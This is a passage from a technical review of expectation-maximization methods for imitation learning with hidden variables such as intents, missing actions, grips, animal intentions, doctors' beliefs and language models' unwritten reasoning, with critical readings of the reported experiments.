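Seo and Unhelkar designed IDIL to learn a policy π(*a* | *s*, *z*) for each intent *z* and an intent rule *g*(*z*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *z*ₜ₋₁) from demonstrations. The intent rule gives the probability of the next intent and replaces both the termination rule and the high-level policy of the options model. The programmer has to fix the number of intents in advance.

IDIL's hard E-step uses the Viterbi algorithm, which Andrew Viterbi published in 1967 for decoding signals, to find the single most probable sequence of intents. Where the forward-backward recursions add up the probabilities of all previous intents, this algorithm keeps only the largest:

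m_t(*z*) = log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *z*) + max over *z*′ of [ m_{t−1}(*z*′) + log *g*(*z* | *s*ₜ, *z*′) ].

At each step, the program also records which *z*′ gave the maximum. After the last step, it picks the best final intent and traces the recorded values back to the start. For T steps and K intents, this takes on the order of T × K² operations.

In the earlier example with the moves left, right, left, the most probable sequence is "go left" throughout. Its posterior probability is 0.63, but the hard E-step treats it as certain. The move to the right therefore trains the "go left" policy with a weight of 1, instead of the 0.67 that exact EM would use. This recording doesn't train the "go right" policy at all.

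The learning half differs from the weighted cloning of earlier sections. It matches how often the learner and the expert visit each state and take each action there:

ρ(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(*s*ₜ = *s*, *a*ₜ = *a*),

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Cloning compares actions only in the states that the expert visited. A learner that matches ρ must also end up in those states, so it has to correct its own drift. The price is that it must practise in the environment to measure its own visits.

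Matching ρ(*s*, *a*) alone leaves the intents ambiguous. *Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proved that how often each combination of state, action, current intent and previous intent occurs determines both rules uniquely. IDIL splits this four-way match into two ordinary imitation problems. One M-step treats the state and current intent as a combined state and learns which action to take. The other treats the state and previous intent as a combined state and learns which intent to choose, as if the intent were an action.

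Both M-steps use IQ-Learn, which Divyansh Garg and colleagues published in 2021. IQ-Learn learns a function Q that scores each action's long-run value, and its policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). IDIL updates its networks once every five practice steps and repeats the E-step after every 200 updates, so it relabels the demonstrations about once every 1,000 practice steps.

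### Option-GAIL and its adversarial M-step

Option-GAIL, the earlier method of Jing and colleagues, uses the same Viterbi E-step. Its M-step extends GAIL to intents. A discriminator D receives a state, an action and the current and previous intents, and estimates the probability that they came from the learner. Reinforcement learning then trains both of the learner's rules with the reward −log D, which is high when the discriminator classifies the learner's behaviour as the expert's.

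As in GAIL, the reward keeps changing during training, which can make this M-step unstable. In Option-GAIL, the discriminator's expert examples also change, because each E-step relabels them. A discriminator that becomes too good also stops being useful, because its rewards for different attempts are so close that they barely indicate which attempt was better. For example, if it assigns D = 0.99 to one attempt and 0.999 to another, the rewards are 0.010 and 0.001.

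*Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2022) independently supports this concern. It describes an EM method that samples intents from the posterior, and reports that the GAIL-based methods in its comparison were unstable.

### What the convergence theorems require

Jing and colleagues proved that the mismatch between learner and expert never rises from one round to the next if the E-step draws intents from the posterior and every M-step reduces the mismatch. Their program isn't certain to meet either condition, because it keeps only the most probable sequence of intents and its adversarial M-step can increase the mismatch. They report that training still converged in their experiments.

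The theorem for IDIL also states that the mismatch never rises. It requires small updates to the policy and approximate agreement between three estimates of the expert's four-way frequencies:

- the frequencies with the intents that the E-step inferred;
- the inferred frequencies of states and intents, multiplied by the current policy's action probabilities;
- the inferred frequencies at one step, carried forward to the next with the current policy, the intent rule and the environment's transitions.

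The updates must be small because improving the policy could otherwise undo progress on the intent rule. This is easy to arrange with a low learning rate. The agreement is much harder to ensure. The estimate that uses the current policy can match the E-step estimate only if the policy already acts as the expert did under the inferred intents, so the theorem describes late training better than early training.

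Its proof also divides each visit among the intents according to their posterior probabilities, while the program gives each visit a single label. Seo and Unhelkar acknowledge that the result guarantees only a local optimum of an approximate objective, so the main evidence for IDIL is its experiments.

### Reward without the right intents

In the MultiGoals tasks, an agent moves around an empty square and must visit two to five landmarks in any order. It earns a reward of 10 for each new landmark and loses 0.1 per step. In OneMover, an agent on a grid carries boxes to a truck. Seo and Unhelkar wrote an expert program for each of these tasks and trained on 50 of its demonstrations. Movers is a version of the box task with a robot teammate. Its 66 demonstrations come from people, and 44 of these demonstrations were used for training.

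| Task | Expert | Cloning | IQ-Learn | Option-GAIL | IDIL | IDIL, 20% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 landmarks | 15.2 | −8.7 | −2.6 | −10.5 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 3 landmarks | 22.3 | −7.1 | 6.1 | −11.3 | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| 4 landmarks | 29.1 | −10.4 | −8.7 | −13.3 | 13.6 | 24.6 |
| 5 landmarks | 40.1 | −6.3 | −10.9 | −12.9 | 27.9 | 32.8 |
| OneMover | −46.8 | −200 | −45.7 | −200 | −45.5 | −46.0 |
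| Movers | −67.6 | −200 | −65.6 | −200 | −68.3 | −68.2 |

The scores are averages over three training runs, and each run's score is the best point on its learning curve. Each point is an average of eight episodes, with a new point every 20,000 practice steps for up to six million steps. Choosing the best of up to 300 noisy points inflates a method's score, which may help explain how IDIL beat the expert with two landmarks. This choice also requires access to the true reward.

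IDIL was far ahead on MultiGoals, where experts at the same position head for different landmarks. But the state there contains only the agent's position, so a policy without memory can't take into account which landmarks the agent has already visited. Cloning and IQ-Learn would therefore struggle even if every expert followed the same route. In IDIL, the intent also serves as a memory. The last intent shows which landmark is left when there are two, but not when there are four, which may partly explain why IDIL scored only 13.6 against the expert's 29.1 with four landmarks. The experiment included no cloned policy with a memory, so it doesn't show whether inferring intents works better than remembering the route.

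IQ-Learn matched the expert on both box tasks without modelling intents. The hidden variable in these tasks is only a preference. Any sensible order of boxes works, and the positions of the boxes show what remains to be done, so a learner can settle on one order and ignore the rest. Cloning scored −200 on the same tasks, so most of the gain over cloning came from matching visits and practising, which IQ-Learn and IDIL both do.

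The M-step also affects performance when the intents are inferred in the same way. Seo and Unhelkar tested a variant of IDIL that learns a single Q function for actions and intents together. The variant scored 1.1 with two landmarks, compared with 16.2 for IDIL, and −152 on Movers, compared with −68. Seo and Unhelkar attribute Option-GAIL's failure on the box tasks to its discriminator, which received each of OneMover's roughly 1,000 states as a separate input.

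### How strong the earlier evidence for intents was

Jing and colleagues had reported much better results for Option-GAIL on simulated robots. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it scored 4,837, close to the demonstrator's 5,006. Cloning scored 589, GAIL scored 2,788, and an EM method that clones with options scored 3,094. The learner did worse when they assigned intents to the demonstrations at random, so the E-step helped.

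A version with the same two-level policy but a discriminator that received only states and actions did equally well on Hopper, a one-legged robot. But on AntPush, where a four-legged robot has to push an obstacle aside to enter a room, it scored 21 instead of 95. This fits the paper's argument that matching states and actions alone leaves the intents ambiguous.

The later experiments weaken the case for intents on these robots. Seo and Unhelkar used the same AntPush demonstrations and found that IQ-Learn, which doesn't model intents, matched the demonstrator's score of 117, while Option-GAIL scored 99. Cloning scored 90 in their experiments, compared with 5 in the earlier paper. A difference that large on the same data must come from how the two groups trained and evaluated their networks. Much of Option-GAIL's original advantage over simpler methods therefore came from comparing it with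 weak versions of them. IDIL also scored 117 with four intents available, so modelling intents didn't hurt performance where they weren't needed.

### What a few intent labels change

The last column of the results table shows IDIL's scores when it received the true intents for 20% of the training trajectories, which is ten demonstrations in the synthetic tasks. Its score rose from 13.6 to 24.6 with four landmarks and from 27.9 to 32.8 with five. The labels made almost no difference with two landmarks or on both box tasks, where IDIL already matched the expert.

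Seo and Unhelkar also measured how often the models trained with labels inferred the right intent on test demonstrations:

| Task | Random guess | Option-GAIL | IDIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 landmarks | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| 5 landmarks | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| OneMover | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Movers | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

IDIL inferred intents least accurately on the box tasks, where it earned as much reward as the expert. High reward is therefore poor evidence that a model has found the expert's intents. The study gives no accuracy figures for models trained without labels, because nothing connects their learned intents with the named ones. It therefore measures how labels affect reward, but not how much they improve inference. A researcher could estimate that improvement by trying every way of matching learned intents to true ones and keeping the most accurate.

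A later experiment with teams produced the opposite combination, accurate intents with low reward. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) extends IDIL to several agents that each see only part of their surroundings. The new method, DTIL, runs the Viterbi algorithm separately for each agent in the E-step. The researchers compared it with BTIL, an older method that infers intents but never practises in the environment. On a two-agent version of Movers with synthetic experts, BTIL inferred about 90% of the intents correctly and DTIL 78%. Yet BTIL scored −150, the same as cloning, while DTIL with labels matched the expert's −99. The researchers attribute BTIL's low score to drift.

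DTIL's advantage over IQ-Learn was small. IQ-Learn applied to each agent separately scored −107 on Movers, against −108 for DTIL without labels, and it did about as well as DTIL on two of the three other tasks that involved intents. In the fourth task, two agents divide their time between two conveyor belts. DTIL scored 16.8 there, IQ-Learn 14.7 and the expert 24.1. Labels raised DTIL's score to 21.6, but its three unlabelled runs varied so much that the size of the gain is uncertain. In two battle simulations with teams of five, DTIL and IQ-Learn both won 47% of the time.

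### Inferring actions from states

When a recording contains only states, the missing actions become the hidden variable. This is known as learning from observations. If the policy has no memory, each action can be inferred from the states just before and after it:

*q*(*a*ₜ) ∝ π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) P(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

The M-step then clones the policy with these weights, as before.

Suppose a boat in a crosswind goes left 90% of the time when the expert steers left and 30% when the expert steers right. In the recordings, it went left from a certain spot 78% of the time. The learner starts with a policy that steers left half the time. If the boat went left, the posterior probability of steering left is 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75. If it went right, it is 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125. The new probability of steering left is the average of these posteriors over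 the recordings, 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.125 = 0.61. Another round gives 0.68, and the policy approaches 0.8, which is correct because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

This worked only because the learner knew what each action does. If it also has to learn the transition probabilities from the recordings, a model in which the expert always steers left and the boat then goes left 78% of the time fits equally well. So does the true model with the names of the two actions swapped. More recordings of the same kind can't show which model is right. The learner needs outside information about the actions, from physics, its own experience or labels.

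### Using known physics

In Wang and colleagues' recordings of human driving, the hidden variables are the controls and a switching mode, which selects one of three or four simple control laws. They write out the exact E-step over both and note that its integrals are generally intractable. They then assume that only one control input could have produced each pair of successive states. The transition factor is then zero for every other input, so the posterior over the controls doesn't depend on the policy, and the controls need to be inferred only once. They calculate the steering angle from the change in the car's rate of turn and the acceleration from the change in speed, then run EM over the modes alone.

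The drivers used a detailed simulator, but their controls were inferred by inverting a much simpler car model, so the inferred controls were only approximate. On a winding road, the learned policy predicted the car's position over three seconds with average errors of 0.27 and 0.31 metres along the two map axes. A neural network cloned from the same inferred controls had errors of 0.36 and 0.39 metres, and assuming constant controls gave errors of 0.58 and 0.62 metres. The cloned network therefore achieved most of the improvement over constant controls without inferring a mode.

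The modes helped more clearly when drivers had to overtake a braking car. The sideways error was 0.18 metres for the full method and 0.28 metres when the choice of mode depended on the recent states and controls but not on the previous mode. Both comparisons rest on little data, since the winding-road test used one recording and the overtaking test used four.

### Using the learner's own experience

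A robot often has no reliable model of its own physics, but it can record its own actions. In 2018, Faraz Torabi and colleagues used such records in behavioural cloning from observation. The learner first explores and trains a model to predict each action from the states before and after it. It then uses the model to infer the actions missing from the expert's recordings and trains a policy to imitate them.

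Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2019), in *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation*, wanted to reduce the exploration. Their method, ILPO, first released in 2018, begins with the expert's recordings alone. It gives a network several unnamed "latent" actions *z* and trains it to predict the change of state Δ for each, with the loss

min over *z* of ‖Δ − G(*s*, *z*)‖².

Training corrects only the closest prediction, so different latent actions specialise in different movements instead of all converging to the average. Choosing the closest prediction is a hard E-step that ignores the policy.

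ILPO then learns how often the expert uses each latent action by matching the average next state. The learner could therefore confuse different policies that have the same average. For example, if the latent actions are left, right and staying still, an expert who goes left and right equally often has the same average movement as one who never moves.

Finally, the learner takes real actions, finds the latent action that best predicts each result, and learns which real action corresponds to it. This mapping depends on the state, because the same command can have opposite effects if the agent is upside down. Edwards and colleagues report that ILPO matched the expert after few steps in the environment and did better than behavioural cloning from observation. Its latent actions don't always match the real ones, since walking into a wall looks like a separate action and an action the expert never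 used doesn't appear.

A more recent method, from *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), skips the model of actions. It labels each expert transition with the action from the most similar transition in the learner's own experience, and stores the distance between the two transitions as an estimate of the label's error. The learner replaces the label whenever it finds a closer match. The policy affects the labels only through the states it explores, as in the method of Vuorio and colleagues. As the learner gets better at reaching the expert's states, it finds closer matches.

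A small distance doesn't guarantee the right label, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. The method therefore follows the expert less when the distance is large or when its own action seems more valuable. It also receives the task's reward. Its returns were up to 130% higher than those of the same kind of reinforcement learning without an expert, but returns don't measure how many labels were correct.

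Sometimes no label can be correct because the learner can't make the expert's moves. For example, if the expert moves along the lines of a grid and the learner can only move diagonally, the learner can't reproduce any of the expert's steps. An extension of the method detects such transitions and looks for another route the learner can take to rejoin the expert's path later. The extension learned up to 64% faster than the methods it was compared with.

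### When the background explains the video better

Researchers now apply ILPO's idea to large collections of video. In LAPO, a method published in 2023, an inference network takes two successive images and outputs a latent action, which another network uses to predict the second image from the first. A policy then learns to predict the latent actions, and a small set of recordings with true actions provides the mapping from latent to true actions. The latent action has limited capacity, so it should keep only what changed between the images. In a clean simulation, that change is mostly the effect of the action, but in a street video it may be a passing pedestrian.

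Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, using four simulated bodies and adding moving backgrounds, a shaking camera and changing colours. LAPO did worse than cloning the few recordings that had action labels. Limiting the code's capacity more tightly can worsen the results, because the background may account for more of the image than the action does. They instead enlarged the code and stopped the network from reconstructing every pixel, among other changes. The latent actions then predicted the true ones eight times better by their measure, but the resulting policy was only slightly better than cloning the labelled recordings.

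The largest gain came from using the labels earlier. When the inference network also trained on the true actions for 2.5% of the data, performance rose 4.2-fold on average, to 44% of what cloning achieved with every action labelled. The other methods had the same labels, but LAPO used them only for the final translation, after the network had learned its codes. By then, a code that follows the background may no longer contain the action. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers also tuned the latent-action methods against all the true actions, which wouldn't be possible with real videos.

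*Segment to Focus* (2026) tries to keep distractors out of the latent actions without using labels at this early stage. The standard procedure it builds on still needs some labelled recordings at the end to connect latent actions to motor commands, because a robot can't carry out latent actions directly.

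## Demonstrations by people and animals

Most of the experts in the last two sections were programs, so researchers could look up the hidden variable and count how often a method had inferred it correctly. Nobody can look up what a mouse wanted at a junction in a maze, so researchers who study people and animals judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour it wasn't trained on, matches labels for part of the data, or agrees with another measurement. Prediction is the easiest of these to test, but different goals or beliefs can lead to the same behaviour, so a model can predict well even if it infers the wrong hidden variable.

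### Inferring an unseen grip

In *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data* (2016), Bogert, Lin and colleagues recorded people sorting 24 balls into two bins by colour, so that a robot arm could learn the task. Half the balls were hard and half were soft clay, which a firm grip deforms. Cameras and motion-capture markers recorded where each ball went and how long each action took, but not the force of the grip. Gentle handling takes longer on average, so the timing is evidence about the grip.

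The method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the reward is a weighted sum of twelve features, with weights θ_k. Eight features stand for putting each of the four types of ball into each bin, and four for handling each type gently. Many distributions over trajectories have the same average feature counts as the person's behaviour. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, picks the distribution that is as even as possible while matching those counts. It has the form

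P(X) ∝ exp( Σ_k θ_k f_k(X) ),

where f_k(X) is the number of times feature *k* occurs in trajectory X.

When the grip is missing, nobody can count the gentle actions directly. Write Y for the recorded part of a trajectory and Z for the hidden grips. The E-step uses the current weights to compute the expected counts,

c_k = average over recordings of Σ_Z P(Z | Y) f_k(Y, Z),

and the M-step treats these as if they were real counts and changes the weights until the model's own average counts match them.

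Suppose gentle grabs are slow 80% of the time and firm grabs 20% of the time, and the person grabs all six red clay balls slowly. If the learner starts with both grips equally likely, each grab is gentle with probability 0.8, so the expected number of gentle grabs is 4.8 out of 6. The M-step then raises the weight for handling red clay gently from 0 to ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which makes a gentle grip four times as probable as a firm one. In the next E-step, the probability that each grab was gentle rises to 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94.

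Bogert and colleagues restart EM from random weights and keep the run with the highest entropy instead of the one with the highest likelihood. At a fixed point, the log-likelihood equals the remaining uncertainty about Z minus the entropy of the whole distribution, so they can end up keeping a model that fits the recordings less well.

They first tested the method in a simulation where the true reward was known. A drone watched a fugitive cross a grid in which forest hid some of the squares. With enough observed runs, the error of the EM method fell to zero, while a maximum-entropy method that ignored the hidden steps kept making errors. For the ball task, each method learned from one person's single run, and the robot arm then sorted 24 balls:

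| Method | Sorted correctly | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, ignoring the grip | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| An earlier method for hidden data | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| EM | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy, with the grip revealed | 23 | 1 | 0 |

A wrong grip dents the clay, which provides a check that doesn't depend on the model. The gap between 11 damaged balls and none is too large to be luck, even in a single run. But the researchers gave the learner a lot of information in advance. They specified that the missing variable was the grip, that it had two values, that gentle handling is slower, and that the type of ball might matter.

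### The same grip from different rewards

The robot trained by EM handled every type of ball in the same way as the one trained with the grip revealed, but the two had learned different rewards. The weight for gentle handling of green clay was 0.011 with EM and 0.499 with full information. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, cites a 2004 result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng that explains how this can happen. Matching the expert's feature counts is enough to imitate the expert, but it doesn't determine the weights.

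The difference would matter if the task changed. The robot dropped a ball in 17% of moves with a gentle grip and 11% with a firm one. With the EM weights, putting a green clay ball in the right bin was worth 0.165, so the gentle grip's extra risk of a drop lowered its expected value by about 0.06 × 0.165 = 0.010, almost as much as the 0.011 gained by being gentle. By this rough calculation, which ignores second attempts, the robot would grip green clay firmly if the gentle grip's drop rate rose to 18%. With the weights from the fully observed data, it would still grip gently, because those weights put almost no value on sorting.

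### Noisy records

A sensor may also record every step, but unreliably. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) extends the EM method to this case. In its example, the learner is a robot that hides from a patrolling robot and can hear it more often than see it. The learner needs an observation model P(*o* | *s*, *a*), which gives the probability of each sound or image for each state and action. The E-step averages the feature counts over every trajectory the patroller might have followed, weighting each one by its probability given the whole sequence of observations.

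A simpler method would pick the most likely state and action at each moment. Shahryari and Doshi object that this ignores what the learner knows about how the patroller moves. A faint noise from the far end of a corridor is poor evidence that the patroller is there if it was at the near end a second ago. Their method could also combine sensors with different amounts of noise. (The formula they print for the trajectory probabilities in the E-step leaves out the observation model, so a program has to multiply it in.)

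The paper reports no experiments, and the authors warn that the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Forward and backward messages should avoid most of the resulting computation, because the feature counts add up one step at a time. With real people, obtaining the observation model is a harder problem, since calibrating it requires some recordings with known states and actions.

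### Intentions of mice

Researchers studying animals often have to discover what the hidden variable is, whereas in the ball task they already knew. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume that a mouse switches between a few intentions, each with its own reward function. As in IQ-Learn, each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's long-run value under the current intention. If a mouse turns left at a junction three times as often as right, the Q of turning left is higher by ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from an action's Q gives its immediate reward, so the method can solve for rewards directly instead of searching for them.

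The E-step uses forward and backward messages, and the M-step re-estimates the probabilities of switching between intentions and solves for the reward for each one. The switching probabilities start near 5%, which favours long stretches with one intention.

The researchers applied this to recordings of mice that had explored a maze with 127 positions in the dark for seven hours. One group was short of water and could find some at the end of one path. When the model had two intentions, the reward map for the first led straight to the water and the map for the second led back to the entrance, so the researchers named the intentions "thirsty" and "tired". On average, "thirsty" was more probable early in a trajectory and "tired" later on.

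The researchers compared their predictions with those of DIRL, an earlier method in which the animal's reward changes smoothly over time. On trajectories held out from training, the two methods scored about the same with one intention, and the new one did clearly better with more than two. In the journal version, Zhu et al. (2024) conclude that steps describe changes of intention better than smooth curves do. However, for the maze they ran their method from ten initializations and kept the run with the best score on the held-out trajectories, which inflates that score. A clustering program had also removed some of the variation between mice from the recordings.

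In a second experiment, nine mice chose between two water spouts, only one of which gave water, and the correct side switched once a mouse was choosing well. The researchers avoided the problem with the starting points by using the training score to choose among them and testing the models on whole held-out sessions. Models with several intentions predicted these sessions substantially better than models with one.

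With three intentions, one amounted to repeating a choice that had worked and changing after a failure. Mice chose correctly 86% of the time under that intention, and 64% and 56% of the time under the other two. These percentages don't independently confirm the intentions, because they come from the same choices that determined the labels. If a rule assigns sensible choices to one intention and odd ones to another, the mouse will appear to have performed better under the first.

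### Choosing the number of intentions

The researchers needed more than held-out prediction to decide how many intentions the mice had. In the maze, prediction kept improving as they added intentions. They chose two because the Bayesian information criterion, a score that includes a penalty for each extra parameter, was worse for larger numbers. In the two-spout task, the criterion supported either two or three, and they chose three because it was easier to interpret biologically.

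Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, found three intentions in the same maze recordings: seeking water, going home and exploring. Their method, PRISM, replaces the fixed switching probabilities with a recurrent network, so a switch can depend on something that builds up over time, such as fatigue. They chose three intentions because the maze had two obvious goals and because adding more intentions improved prediction less. An earlier method, SWIRL, had found similar intentions, but the agreement is weak confirmation because SWIRL used the same mice and also assumed a small number of reward functions.

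PRISM's held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. But the network's input at each step includes the mouse's current action. That is correct in an E-step, which should use the action as evidence, but it means the score doesn't measure prediction. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and a model has one intention that goes left 90% of the time and another that goes right 90% of the time. A prediction made without seeing the turn gives each direction a probability of 0.5 and scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. A network that receives the turn as input can choose the matching intention and score ln 0.9 = −0.11.

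PRISM has this advantage too if Sheng and colleagues used the same network output for their held-out score, as their formulas suggest. This advantage may partly explain why the score kept rising, from −0.87 with one intention to −0.52 with six. In the maze, penalties for rapid switching limit the effect but don't remove it.

They also tested PRISM on recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The score again rose with every added intention, up to the six they tried. They presented the version with four because with five or more the segments became too short to name. The four corresponded roughly to approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. These names can help a reader follow a long recording, but they aren't evidence that people have four intentions, because the number was chosen to give segments that could be named.

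The same paper also tested the methods on a simulated agent whose true rewards were known. The agent headed for a goal and grew more likely to give up each time it met a barrier. PRISM predicted its actions better than any other method. For the intention to reach the goal, however, a method that assumed only one intention recovered the reward slightly more accurately, with an error of 2.06 compared with 2.40 for PRISM. The difference is about as large as the variation between PRISM's test runs, so the two may be equally good at recovering this reward, but PRISM's better predictions did not bring a more accurate one. For the intention to give up, PRISM had the lower error, 5.60 compared with 6.74.

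### Doctors who can't observe the disease

A doctor sees test results but not the disease itself, so a decision depends on what the doctor believes. Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, infer these beliefs from medical records. They represent a belief as a probability *b*(*s*) for each possible state of the patient, and assume that the doctor updates it after each action *a* and result *o* by

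*b*′(*s*′) ∝ Σ_s *b*(*s*) T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) O(*o* | *a*, *s*′).

T describes how the doctor thinks the disease progresses, and O describes how often the doctor thinks each result occurs in each state. Either can be wrong. Each action has a typical belief at which doctors take it, and the doctor is most likely to choose the action whose typical belief is closest to their current belief.

INTERPOLE fits these parameters with an EM-like procedure. The E-step computes the probability of each sequence of disease states, and the M-step improves T, O and the typical beliefs by gradient steps. T and O are fitted both to the recorded test results, which move the estimates towards the true values, and to the doctor's decisions, which move them towards what the doctor believes.

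Different beliefs can explain the same decisions. Suppose a doctor initially thinks a patient is equally likely to be healthy or sick, and declares the patient healthy after two negative tests. If the doctor thinks sick patients test negative a third as often as healthy ones, the probability of health after two negatives is 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.90. If the doctor thinks sick patients test negative two thirds as often, the probability is 1/(1 + 4/9) = 0.69. An observer can't tell from this decision whether the doctor requires 90% confidence and trusts the test, or accepts 69% and trusts it less. Longer sequences with mixed results can help because they show how the doctor weighs a positive result against a negative one.

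Hüyük and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind, with a doctor who overestimated how reliable a negative result was. INTERPOLE correctly found that the doctor required about 90% confidence before stopping. A method that estimated the test's true accuracy and then assumed the doctor knew it reproduced the decision to stop after two negatives, but put the threshold at about 70%. In another simulation, with an unbiased doctor, INTERPOLE and a reward-based method predicted when the doctor would stop testing almost equally well, with errors of 5.38 and 5.42. But the reward-based method's error in inferring the doctor's beliefs was over 40 times larger.

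They then applied INTERPOLE to 1,737 patients from a database on Alzheimer's disease, to explain when doctors ordered a brain scan. According to the fitted model, 6.5% of patients seemed to get a scan later than they should have, and 19% of the scans may have been unnecessary. These results can't be checked against the doctors' actual beliefs, which were not recorded. The model also predicted the orders poorly. Given one visit with a scan and one without, it would pick out the one with the scan only about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A cloned policy with a memory did only slightly better, at 61%. Doctors may have had reasons that the database lacks, such as a patient's refusal, and in the model these would appear as beliefs about the disease.

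All nine clinicians in a survey preferred the inferred beliefs to the raw medical history as a description of a patient's case. This shows that the beliefs are easy to read, but the clinicians couldn't know whether the beliefs were accurate. Hüyük and colleagues claim only to explain how the doctors effectively behaved, not to have found their real intentions.

### Asking people for their goal

A more direct check is to ask the demonstrators about their goals. In *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2022), Seo and Unhelkar had 33 people work with a simulated robot on two carrying tasks. In Movers, the partners have to lift each box together. In Cleanup, each can carry a bag alone, so they do best by choosing different bags. The program regularly asked participants where they were heading, which gave the researchers a goal label for every step.

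BTIL, later compared with DTIL, gives each team member a separate intent because teammates may misunderstand each other. The E-step runs forward and backward messages over every combination of intents, which means 25 combinations for two teammates with five possible intents each. The M-step adds a small starting count to every action so that rare actions remain possible. For a labelled recording, the learner uses the label instead of the posterior.

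Seo and Unhelkar trained BTIL on two thirds of the recordings and used the rest to test how often it inferred the reported goal:

| Labels used in training | Movers | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86% | 70% |
| Half | 84% | 65% |
| One fifth | 80% | 58% |
| None, with a random policy | 28% | 23% |

So a fifth of the labels was enough to achieve most of the accuracy. But the experiment didn't include a version trained only on the labelled fifth, so it doesn't show how much the unlabelled recordings helped. In simulations, adding 180 unlabelled recordings to 20 labelled ones did bring the learned policies closer to the true ones.

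One weakness of the labels is that participants could pick up only the box they had selected, so reporting a goal also changed what they could do. This ties the label more closely to behaviour than an unspoken goal would be, and probably makes the goal easier to infer. The labels were still necessary, because IQ-Learn matched the participants' score on the Movers recordings without modelling intents.

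### Evidence from outside the model

Most demonstrators can't report their goals, and constant questions would disturb many tasks. In *Factorial Agent Markov Model*, Orlov-Savko, Jain and colleagues (2022) suggest getting some labels from body sensors, such as fatigue from heart activity, brain waves or pupil size. Their model allows several hidden factors at once, but they tested it only on simulated agents. Sensor labels would need validation, because a pupil can widen for reasons other than the one under study.

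*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers how rewarding mice found each of their movements and compares the results with measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical whose release is related to reward. It uses 159 recordings of mice moving freely without any reward from the experimenters. The correlation was about 0.3, so the inferred rewards accounted for about 9% of the variation in dopamine. This is modest, but the dopamine data didn't come from the model's assumptions about behaviour. The correlation therefore supports the view that the inferred rewards contain some real information, though not that each one is correct.

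*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) tests its method on simulated animals first. Such a test can show that a method recovers the true rewards if the animal behaves as the model assumes, but real animals and people may not behave that way. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a model with switching intentions to games in which players choose how much to pay into a common pot. A player who pays nothing may be greedy, or may be punishing others for paying too little.

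An experimenter can separate such explanations by changing the hidden variable directly. The maze experiment came close, because a second group of mice had unlimited water. Zhu and colleagues found no "thirsty" intention in that group and labelled its two intentions "exploring" and "tired". But that group's maze had no water, so even a thirsty mouse couldn't have learned to head for the spout. A better test would keep the water in the maze, let some mice drink beforehand, and check whether the model gives them a lower probability of being thirsty.

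## Language models: unwritten reasoning as the hidden variable

The models of mice in the last section allowed only a few possible intentions. The reasoning behind a written sentence could take too many forms to list, but a language model can write candidate thoughts, and weighting those candidates gives an approximate E-step.

In imitation learning terms, a text is a demonstration, the text so far is the state, and the next token (a word or part of one) is the action. The language model is the policy because it gives each possible next token a probability, so ordinary training on text is behavioural cloning. The hidden variable is the reasoning that the writer did but left out. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band et al., 2025) gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton's remark that "GPT-4 is humanity's butterfly". The unwritten reasoning combines some knowledge of how GPT-4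 learned from human writing with a comparison to a caterpillar's metamorphosis.

Let X be a piece of text and Z a thought that might lie behind it. Most of the hidden variables in earlier sections began as numbered contexts or arbitrary codes. Here the learner starts with a useful prior p(Z), because a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning. Its thoughts are also in ordinary language, so people can read them.

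### Keeping the thoughts that work

The first methods of this kind needed questions with known answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, among the precursors of today's reasoning models. In STaR, a model writes reasoning and an answer for each question, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process.

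This filter is a sampled E-step. The model writes a thought Z with probability p(Z) and then the right answer with probability p(answer | Z), so the thoughts that pass the filter are samples from the posterior, which is proportional to p(Z) p(answer | Z). When the model got a question wrong, STaR showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. Those thoughts come from a different distribution, and STaR didn't correct for the difference.

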